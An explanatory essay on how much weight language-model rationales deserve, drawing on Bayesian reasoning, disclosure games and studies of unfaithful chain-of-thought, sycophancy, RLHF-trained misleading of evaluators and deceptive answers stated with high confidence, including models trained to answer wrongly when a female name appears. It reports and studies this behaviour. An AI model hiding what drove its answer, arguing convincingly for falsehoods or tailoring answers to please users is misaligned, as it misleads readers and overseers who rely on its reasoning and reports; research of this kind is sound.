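# Language model rationales and false justifications in public debate

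## What a model's reasons are worth as evidence

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, explains its answers and argues a case on request.

A language model can argue for a true claim or a false one, and the two arguments read much the same. People see these arguments in a chat window, and also in speeches, comment threads and articles that others have copied them into. Experiments can measure how the arguments affect readers, but the results are hard to judge without comparing them to how confident readers would be if they gave the reasons exactly the weight they deserve.

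The Great Wall of China is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon. It is only a few metres wide, and from the Moon the eye cannot make out anything on Earth much narrower than 100 kilometres. A model can still generate true statements to support the claim that it is visible: the Wall runs for more than 20,000 kilometres, counting every branch and every dynasty; it is the longest structure people have ever built; it follows ridges where a low sun gives it a long shadow; and astronauts have photographed parts of it from orbit.

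### Plausible, faithful and true

A *rationale* is a text that gives reasons for a claim or an answer. A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. Companies that run these models show users the full trace, a summary or nothing. A *post-hoc explanation* is a rationale that the model writes to justify an answer that already exists. If a user asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, gets only a yes and then asks why, the reply is a post-hoc explanation.

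A rationale is *plausible* if it convinces readers, whether or not it is true, and *faithful* if it accurately describes what caused the model to give its answer. Some researchers also call a summary faithful when it sticks to the document it summarises, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against confusing the two senses. Suppose a model answers yes because the Wall story is popular and turns up often in its training text. Its remarks about length and shadows are then plausible but unfaithful. The faithful rationale would be that many people have written this sentence before, which would persuade hardly anyone.

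*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the imbalance to training, which rewards human-like answers and so makes explanations sound right by default. Faithfulness is much harder to establish because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the proxies' results can differ across tasks and models. People also give plausible explanations that are unfaithful. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) recalls experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for their choices even though the outcomes had been secretly changed.

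An unfaithful rationale can still be useful to a reader who only wants to know about the Wall, because its claims are true or false regardless of what produced them. Faithfulness matters when she uses the rationale to judge the model, for instance to decide whether it had any basis for answering yes.

### Three routes to a false rationale

The simplest way for a model to produce a false justification is by mistake, without anyone wanting a wrong answer. The model has learned a popular myth or invents a fact (a "hallucination"), and bases its reasons on it.

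A user may also want support for a view. A quizmaster who likes the Wall story might ask for three reasons to believe it, or just mention that she believes it. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user's opinion *sycophancy*. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) distinguish it from hallucination because it skews which responses the user gets and need not introduce any falsehood.

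Someone who knows better can also mislead people deliberately, as when a tour company orders the same text for its brochure. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The brochure has features of both, because readers can inspect every sentence but are still deceived, even though every sentence is true. Psychologists call this use of true statements to deceive *paltering*.

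The model may write identical text in all three cases. The text's value as evidence depends on how readily the model would have written such a text for a false claim, and that differs from case to case.

### How researchers measure the effect

The *persuasive effect* of an argument is the change in belief or attitude that it causes, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Batista and Griffiths, for example, asked people in each of three rounds to rate how likely their current answer was to be right, then subtracted the first rating from the last. Other researchers compare readers with a control group that did not get the argument, to avoid counting changes that would have happened anyway as persuasion.

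*Reliance* is how often people follow a model's answers, and it needs to be measured separately for right and wrong answers. Someone who follows 90% of each has high reliance but no *discrimination*, the ability to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If a well-calibrated reader is 70% confident in each of a set of claims, about 70% of them are true. The *calibration gap* is the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence.

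The persuasive effect is the same size whether people move ten points towards a truth or towards a falsehood, so its size alone cannot show whether anyone ended up better informed.

### How far a good argument should move a reader

Suppose a reader gives the Wall claim a 30% chance and then reads the model's case for it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells her what to do, and it is easiest to use with odds:

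posterior odds = prior odds × P(argument | claim true) / P(argument | claim false)

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before she reads the argument, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely she was to come across this argument if the claim is true than if it is false.

A reader who thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true has odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If a model can write a good case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones (the figures are only illustrative), the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. A good case from the model should then raise her odds only to 0.45 and her probability to about 31%. If she instead treats the argument as three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, her odds rise to 1.29 and her probability to about 56%. She now thinks the claim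 is more probable than not, and some 25 points of her confidence come from misjudging how easy the argument was to write.

A failed attempt would have been more informative. With the same figures, the model fails on 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so a weak case should halve the odds that the claim is true, lowering its probability from 30% to about 18%. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* recommends asking whether the evidence in an article supporting a claim is stronger or weaker than you expected, and lowering your confidence in the claim if it is weaker. Readers should set that expectation high when the article comes from a fluent model.

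A model's answers can still be useful evidence. The 95 and 90 figures apply to a model told what to argue. If an assistant answers nine in ten neutral questions of this kind correctly, whether the true answer is yes or no, its yes is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That yes raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 30% to 79%. The increase comes from the answer and the assistant's track record, and the attached rationale adds little, since a wrong yes would have come with one too. Anyone who receives a rationale second-hand would therefore want to see the prompt to check whether the question was neutral, but usually can't.

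People may triple the odds because doing so used to be about right. A well-made text once took effort and knowledge, and people with a bad case had less of both to put into one. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely workers on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for one-off digital jobs, tailored their written proposals to each coding job. Before language models spread, employers treated an increase of one standard deviation in tailoring like a $26 cut in the worker's bid, where bids ran from $30 to $250. This was reasonable because tailoring predicted whether the worker would complete the job, but it stopped doing so after language models spread.

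*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication when researchers wrote unaided, but with a worse chance when a detector found signs of a model's help. Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. The detector makes mistakes, and the preprints end in June 2024, well before today's models. Both studies also concern the quality of workers and papers rather than the truth of claims. But they do show the likelihood ratio for a sign of quality falling to about 1 once everybody could produce that sign easily, and in the preprints it seems to have fallen below 1.

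*The Bottom Line*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, comes close to giving a made-to-order argument no weight at all. It contrasts a curious inquirer, who studies two boxes for signs of a diamond and then writes down an estimate, with a clever arguer, who writes the conclusion first because a box's owner has paid for it. In the essay, the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner bid more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that for many false claims a clever arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case, and that a reader who is typically easy to convince of false claims is "convinced by the wrong things".

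That objection seems right, and it shows that the likelihood ratio depends on the reader's standards as well as on the writer. Suppose she counts a case as good only if it answers the strongest objection with figures she can look up, and a model can do that for 60% of true claims and 6% of false ones. These numbers are also invented, but they give a ratio of 10, so a good case raises her confidence in the claim from 30% to 81%.

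### What the advocate left out

The argument that the Great Wall of China is visible from space cites the wall's length and omits its width. In Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky uses a coin to illustrate the problem with such selective evidence. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker would have named three heads whenever at least three came up, it is 59%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%. The report is the same in all three cases, so a listener has to consider how the speaker chose what to include.

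Yudkowsky also warns against using the filter as an excuse to ignore unwelcome facts. The Wall is more than 20,000 kilometres long, and length makes things easier to see, so a reader who had not known the length should give that fact its full weight. She should then consider what the argument leaves out. Twelve people have walked on the Moon, and an advocate who could quote one of them as having seen the Wall would surely have opened with that.

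Economists have worked out when that kind of inference protects the reader. They call the situation a *persuasion game*, in which one side holds facts that it can prove and may withhold but cannot invent. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart of lifetime costs favours one model. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Milgrom each showed that under ideal conditions nothing stays hidden. Buyers assume the worst of a silent seller, so the seller with the best facts discloses them. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has the second-best facts at most, so the next seller discloses too, and so on.

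Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game in which senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were less sceptical about the missing information than the theory requires, unless they got repeated feedback.

The result also fails when the reader does not know how much evidence the other side had to choose from. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) analyses a sender who has a large body of genuine data and drops unfavourable observations until the rest looks like the complete data of someone with a better case. Senders with plenty of data and bad news gain, while those with little data or good news lose because they disclose everything and are still suspected of hiding something. A language model looks like an extreme version of the data-rich sender, since it can draw on a large share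 of everything people have written and the reader does not know how many unfavourable facts it left out.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge evidence that someone else has selected, using 414 students. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn 45% of the balls carried the letter A, and in the yellow urn 10% did. A sender saw the urn's colour, drew some balls, and showed one to a receiver. The surer the receiver became that the urn was red, the more the sender earned. When senders drew a single ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of red at 0.82 on average, which matches Bayes' rule. When senders drew 50 balls and chose one to show, an A should have meant almost nothing, since even a yellow urn yields at least one A in more than 99% of such draws. Receivers still put the chance of red at 0.64.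 This was partly justified, because a minority of senders were unwilling to show a misleading ball. Given how senders actually behaved, the researchers estimate that the average guess should have been about 26 percentage points lower with 50 balls than with one, but it was only about 17 points lower.

Asking for more reasons helped only when senders had few to choose from. With ten balls to choose from, senders who could show three conveyed far more about the urn than senders who could show one, because a yellow urn yields three As in ten draws only 7% of the time. With 50 balls, showing three instead of one made almost no difference, because a yellow urn yields three As in 50 draws nearly 90% of the time. If a model has as many facts to choose from as it seems to, a list of ten supporting points may be hardly better evidence than a list of three.

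The effect of selecting facts can also build up over a conversation. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated conversations between perfectly rational users and a chatbot. In each of 100 rounds, the user stated an opinion, and the chatbot sometimes replied with whichever of two true facts best supported it. Even when the chatbot did this in only a tenth of its replies, more users reached 99% confidence in a falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic were misled much less often, but some still were. The simulation shows that true statements alone can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they mislead real users, who have other sources of information.

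Batista and Griffiths tested a related prediction on 557 people, who had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 (all even numbers) while a chatbot supplied further examples. Of those given random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using an unmodified chatbot. The unmodified chatbot's users also grew more confident, by about as much as people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because more people dropped out of the random group, and people given deliberately confirming examples did not do significantly worse than those given disconfirming ones.

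The traditional remedy is an opponent. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Competition may be unnecessary if the person deciding is strategically sophisticated and well informed, and it is not generally sufficient otherwise. An opponent would help a great deal with the Wall, because anyone arguing the other side will start with its width. Yudkowsky likewise thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but expects less of them on questions with many sides.

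### Reasons the reader had missed

The 31% figure applies to a reader who learns only that a good case exists. Real readers also see the case itself, and someone who gave the Wall claim a 30% chance had evidently not considered everything.

Suppose the model instead argues that the Wall can't be seen from the Moon. The Wall is about six metres wide, and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. The eye can't separate details finer than about a sixtieth of a degree, which at that distance is more than 100 kilometres. She can look up the three numbers and do the calculation herself, so it doesn't matter who asked for the text or how many false claims the same model could have defended. Her 30% should fall to almost nothing, even though the model may have written the argument to order.

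The value of a model's reasons as evidence depends on whether checking the stated steps settles the question. In arithmetic it does, because no omitted fact can overturn a valid proof. But whether a policy worked or a medicine is safe depends on a body of evidence, and any one argument presents only a small part of it. For example, a reader who checked every fact cited in the case that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would find no mistake, and might well end up believing this false claim.

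## How models come to give reasons for false claims

A language model writes text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model gives its answer first, the reasons that follow have to fit that answer. For example, after a model has falsely stated that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the most likely text after "because" is something about the wall's length or long shadows, and this explanation will read as smoothly as a correct one.

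Language models often answer better when they write out their reasons first. To find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres, for example, a model can write down that the third side is 13 centimetres, and then it only has to add three numbers. Researchers call these intermediate steps a *chain of thought*. The steps also look like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat them as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers that use the technique and found that about 22% relied on the steps as an account of the model's internal reasoning. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 40% did so.

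### Steps that leave out the cause

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasons can be badly wrong about how it reached its answer. As Barez and colleagues recount, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. On new questions the models often picked that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the ordering in their written reasons, and instead gave detailed arguments for whichever option they had picked. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post critical of this literature, describes the experiment as a rejection of the simplest picture, in which the question determines the written reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

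In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on two models with long reasoning traces. They added one of six kinds of hint, such as a note giving the answer, to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete.

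Lindsey and colleagues looked inside a model while it worked on a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The written derivation went from an intermediate value of 0.8 to 4, but internally the model had started from 4 and worked backward to a value that would lead there. They also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, without a hint, correctly added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct method but leaves out the lookup table.

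Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found models that answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of the two rationales must then support a false claim. Such contradictions made up a fairly small share of the answers.

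### What the trace contains and the answer omits

Newer models mention hints more often, though it is hard to tell by how much. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched from their original answer to the hinted one in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint in these runs, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size.

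Those rates look much better than the 25% and 39% from 2025, but DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the choice of classifier alone can change a measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than any single rate. In Young's study, traces acknowledged hints that looked like cheating more often than ordinary social pressure. They acknowledged a leaked answer key 79% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 54% of the time, and a claim that the model had given the same answer before 36% of the time.

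The gap between the trace and the answer that users see is much larger. Young searched both for words such as "professor" and "grader", and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword counts are crude, since a model can mention a professor without relying on the professor's opinion, but miscounting is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Someone who copies the visible answer into a comment thread passes on the reasons without the hint.

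### When written steps do shape the answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A model computes with too many internal values at once for a few paragraphs to record them all. They first reproduced the usual finding in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought behind a hint-driven answer did not mention the hint. When they replaced those chains with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and about 60% changed in one, so the written steps had affected at least some of the answers.

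They also had the models answer the same questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or was a black square next to an option, extra attempts made little difference.

So written steps can affect the answer even when they omit something important. But for a reader, the omission may be as bad as an invented reason. She sees only one chain of thought, not 16, and if the professor's opinion flipped the answer, she can't discount that opinion unless the explanation mentions it. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that identifies the causally important factors, which doesn't require a record of every internal step. A hint that flipped the answer is, by definition, causally important.

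METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, makes a more practical case for written reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its experiments suggest that chains of thought may contain enough information for developers to monitor models, even if incomplete. METR recommends treating the text more as a scratchpad for long or heavily planned tasks than as a story about the model's reasoning. This seems right for hard problems, because a model that cannot do a long calculation in one go has to write down steps that reveal a good deal of what it did. But a model can make the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon without working through any steps, so its written reasoning need not reveal why it gave that answer.

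The steps a model writes down can differ from the calculation it performs, even in arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote that a triangle's longest side was 16 centimetres, when it was 13, and then used 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change. Anyone following the written steps would have got the perimeter wrong.

Wang proposes testing explanations of this kind by having a second system write reasons for the answer after seeing only the answer. If its reasons are as coherent and convincing as the original ones, then coherence and persuasiveness can't show that the original ones describe where the answer came from. Wang is writing about models that explain people's decisions, but the test works just as well for a model that explains its own. Any current model, given the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, could write the paragraph about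 length and shadows. A fluent rationale is about equally likely whether the model worked out the answer, copied it from a hint or repeated a myth, so it provides almost no evidence about which of these happened.

Missing steps are also hard to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical or Compliant?* that omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning of six models that interpret images. They then showed each of 800 people one piece of reasoning about a moral situation. Readers flagged an error in 69% of the pieces with a contradiction, 39% of those with an omission, and 16% of the sound ones.

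### Training on approval

The experiments with hints explain how a model's rationale can differ from what caused its answer, but not why rationales for wrong answers are so convincing. Part of the reason is probably *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People judge a large number of answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly with the reward model. None of these steps requires checking whether an answer is true, so RLHF can reward convincing errors even when developers want accuracy. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage guessing, and some developers train models specifically to persuade.

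To measure this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They used two versions of the reward model, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgements of answers to this kind of question. They also trained a separate model to write short programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because they had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests.

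Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about the stories, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run the code. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved more of the answers produced after it.

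| Task | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators worked diligently. They used the full three minutes on the stories, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training than before. But the training made the model's bad arguments more convincing. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the flaw easy to notice, while the trained model defended the same answer throughout. On a passage about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented economic statistics,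 which persuaded an evaluator to agree. The trained model's programs passed the evaluators' own tests more often, and their code was harder to read.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious problem with these numbers. They examined the code and found that the training had cut each story to under 500 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the training examples did not contain enough of the story to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could learn little except how to sound convincing.

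The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, this time with the full stories, a newer Llama model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned to do little better than guess. They had the computing budget to study only one setting and did not repeat the tests on people. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were too long for the model's input, a milder version of the same fault.

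The human results still matter, because evaluators who did have the passages accepted 70% of the wrong answers from one of the trained models. But together the two studies support a narrower claim than Wen and colleagues' title. Training on approval produces convincing errors when the judge cannot check the answer, but it can teach accuracy when the judge can check it and the model is able to get it right. Wen and colleagues' control experiment fits this claim, since models rewarded for correctness misled people far less.

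How much this matters for public debate depends on how often raters can check the answers they rate. They can check an answer about a triangle by doing the calculation, but when they rate an argument about whether a minimum-wage rise led to job losses, they are closer to the position of the reward model that was not given the story.

### Siding with the user

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. Users are often especially poor judges of answers that support their views. Wen and colleagues list sycophancy, assertiveness and length among the qualities that lead people to approve flawed answers. Young reports that Sharma and colleagues found that five assistants consistently shifted towards answers users had suggested.

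Suppose the quizmaster who likes the Wall story thinks it has a 60% chance of being true. If she asks a neutral question, and the assistant answers nine in ten such questions correctly, a yes should raise her confidence to 93%. But suppose she mentions her opinion first, and the assistant repeats the user's opinion in three conversations out of ten. A yes is then about 2.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it should raise her confidence only to 79%. A no is as strong evidence as before, because the assistant never says no to please her, and it should lower her confidence to 14%. These figures are invented, but whenever an assistant tends to agree with users, its disagreement is better evidence than its agreement.

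She could make this correction if she knew that her opinion had influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested how often she could learn this from the trace. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added material showing, for instance, that the user was liberal or conservative. This material was either a plain summary or raw emails, notes or browsing history. It arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, as when an assistant looks up a user's files.

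Answers took the user's apparent side in 43–58% of the counted cases. Some would have done so anyway, although the researchers excluded questions on which the same model took a firm position when it had no information about the user. Among the answers that took the user's side, every model's traces were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the information came through a tool rather than a message, and also when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Assistants that read their users' mail and remember past conversations work under these conditions. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between messages and tools by at most seven percentage points.

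Reading the trace also did little to help detect tailoring. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to pick out the answers that followed the user's preference. With the trace, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the trace, it did at most two percentage points worse. This counts against the scratchpad view, at least on questions of opinion, where a model has little need to work anything out in writing.

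People who use agreeable models can end up more certain without being better informed. Batista and Griffiths explain the growing confidence in their number-sequence experiment with a model of a rational user who assumes the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world. The chatbot is actually drawing them from what her hypothesis predicts, so each example looks like a successful test. If her hypothesis is right, she only gets a narrow view of the subject, but if it is wrong, she can become very sure of it on very little evidence. Rathje and colleagues (2025), cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), found that sycophantic AI also made attitudes more extreme and increased overconfidence.

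### Firm answers that the model rates as probably false

An assistant that sides with the user, or argues well for a wrong answer, might still give a different verdict if asked separately whether the answer was true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to give two ratings from 0 to 1 with every answer. *Belief* is how likely the model rated the answer to be factually correct, and *commitment* is how firmly it said it could defend the answer against a challenge. Belief here is a number the model writes down, which may not match anything inside the model.

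The gap between belief and commitment was clearest when models were told to give a wrong answer. They rated their belief in these deceptive answers at only 0.05 to 0.12, but their commitment to them at 0.21 to 0.52. When the prompt also included a demand for as much certainty as possible, commitment rose in every comparison. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, it rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while belief stayed below 0.08.

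Much of this may be role-play, since the models were following instructions. Stronger evidence comes from scenarios that put the model under pressure, such as through conflicting goals, without instructing it to say anything false. A monitoring model flagged between 8% and 57% of the answers as deceptive, depending on the model and the set of scenarios. For Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, commitment exceeded belief in the flagged answers in all eight comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.31, while belief exceeded commitment in the other answers every time. The researchers also showed each answer to the same model again in a new conversation, without the original instructions. Flagged answers still got belief ratings of only 0.16 to 0.56, compared with about 0.8 for the rest.

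Readers can see how firmly an answer is stated, but not the doubt behind it. Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing any ratings. In 78% of the pairs, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer rated higher for commitment. Other differences between the answers may explain some of that preference.

Training can widen the gap between a model's belief and its commitment to an answer, even when the training examples don't mention confidence. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples that favoured the unethical option in a dilemma. On one set of new scenarios, the share of its deceptive answers with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40%, while its belief hardly changed.

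This suggests a simple check, asking the model how likely its answer is to be true. In scenarios where the model wasn't asked for a falsehood, a deceptive answer from Qwen got a lower belief rating than an honest one nearly nine times out of ten, and one from GLM between seven and eight times out of ten. The check fails when the model has learned the falsehood itself in training. Some models in the study had learned to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained a female name, and two of them gave those wrong answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. A model that had picked up the Wall myth from its training text would probably argue for the myth and then rate it as very likely true.

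## What an added explanation does to readers

Researchers measure how an assistant's reasons affect readers by showing one group a bare answer, such as "yes", and another group the same answer with a paragraph of reasons. If some of the answers are wrong, researchers can also see whether the reasons help people notice the errors.

### Empty reasons at the copier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the best-known experiment on empty reasons. In a university library, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush").

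When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed to the request with no reason, 93% to the request with an empty reason and 94% to the request with a real reason. When the experimenter had more pages, the empty reason made no difference (24% agreed with or without it), while the real reason raised agreement to 42%. The researchers concluded that people respond to small favours by following a script in which any reason will do, but consider the reason itself once the favour inconveniences them.

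Popular accounts tend to report the first result and leave out the second. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, quotes a business book which claims that the power lies in the word "because" and not in the reason. The data can't support that claim. The effect of the empty reason on small favours comes from two groups of 15 people, in which 9 agreed to the bare request and 14 agreed when given the empty reason. Over small and large favours together, 37.5% agreed to the bare request, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the real reason did better. Gelman calculates a standard error of 11 percentage points for the 12.5-point gap between the first two figures, which makes the gap too uncertain to rely on.

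A partial replication also failed to find the effect. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports that people at a copier complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further experiments compared such reasons with the original requests, and neither reproduced the 1978 result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the business book. Letting a stranger use the copier is also different from believing what the stranger says.

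### Explaining a claim and then believing it

Experiments in which people write the reasons themselves provide better evidence that reasons affect belief. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some participants then wrote an explanation of the link. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the case studies were fictitious and asked what they personally believed.

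Beliefs of this kind can outlast the evidence for them. Anderson's *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories* cites earlier research showing that this happens partly because people come up with causal explanations for what they believe. That makes sense, because someone who has reasoned that cautious firefighters reach people too late still has that explanation after learning that the firefighters never existed. One remedy Anderson examines is counterexplanation, in which people explain why the opposite might be true.

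In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed studies in which people had to explain or imagine a possibility, and found that they then became more confident that it was true. Koehler argues that people explain a claim by temporarily assuming it and asking how well it would account for the evidence. On this view, any task that makes people treat a claim as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Hirt and Markman describe the same pattern for future events, which people rate as more likely after explaining how those events might happen.

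These findings apply only indirectly to someone reading a model's rationale, because she hasn't written anything herself. But to follow the argument that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, she has to picture the long shadow on the ridges, and Koehler's account suggests that this might be enough to make her more confident in the claim. Tešić and Hahn summarise the research as consistently showing that an explanation of an event makes people more confident in it, and note that simple explanations are easier to believe.

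### Wrong verdicts with and without reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested the effect of a language model's reasons on people who only read them. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw a verdict from an AI system and could change their minds. About half of the verdicts were wrong. As Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, explain in an earlier version of the paper, 289 of the participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the other 300 also saw reasons written by GPT-3. (The earlier version gives a total of 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia.)

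One of the false headlines was that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's supporting explanation was that the organisation was about to launch a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

The published regression implies the following average ratings after people had seen the verdict:

| Headline and verdict | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
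|---|---|---|
| False headline, correct verdict | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, correct verdict | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, wrong verdict | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect came from the verdict. Without any reasons, a wrong verdict left belief in false headlines 0.71 points higher than a correct one, and belief in true headlines 1.01 points lower. Reasons for the wrong verdict moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline, or about 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The paper's text gives larger figures for true headlines, 1.72 for the verdict and 0.72 for the reasons, but these overstate the fall in belief because they are interaction terms, which measure the difference between the effects on true and false headlines.

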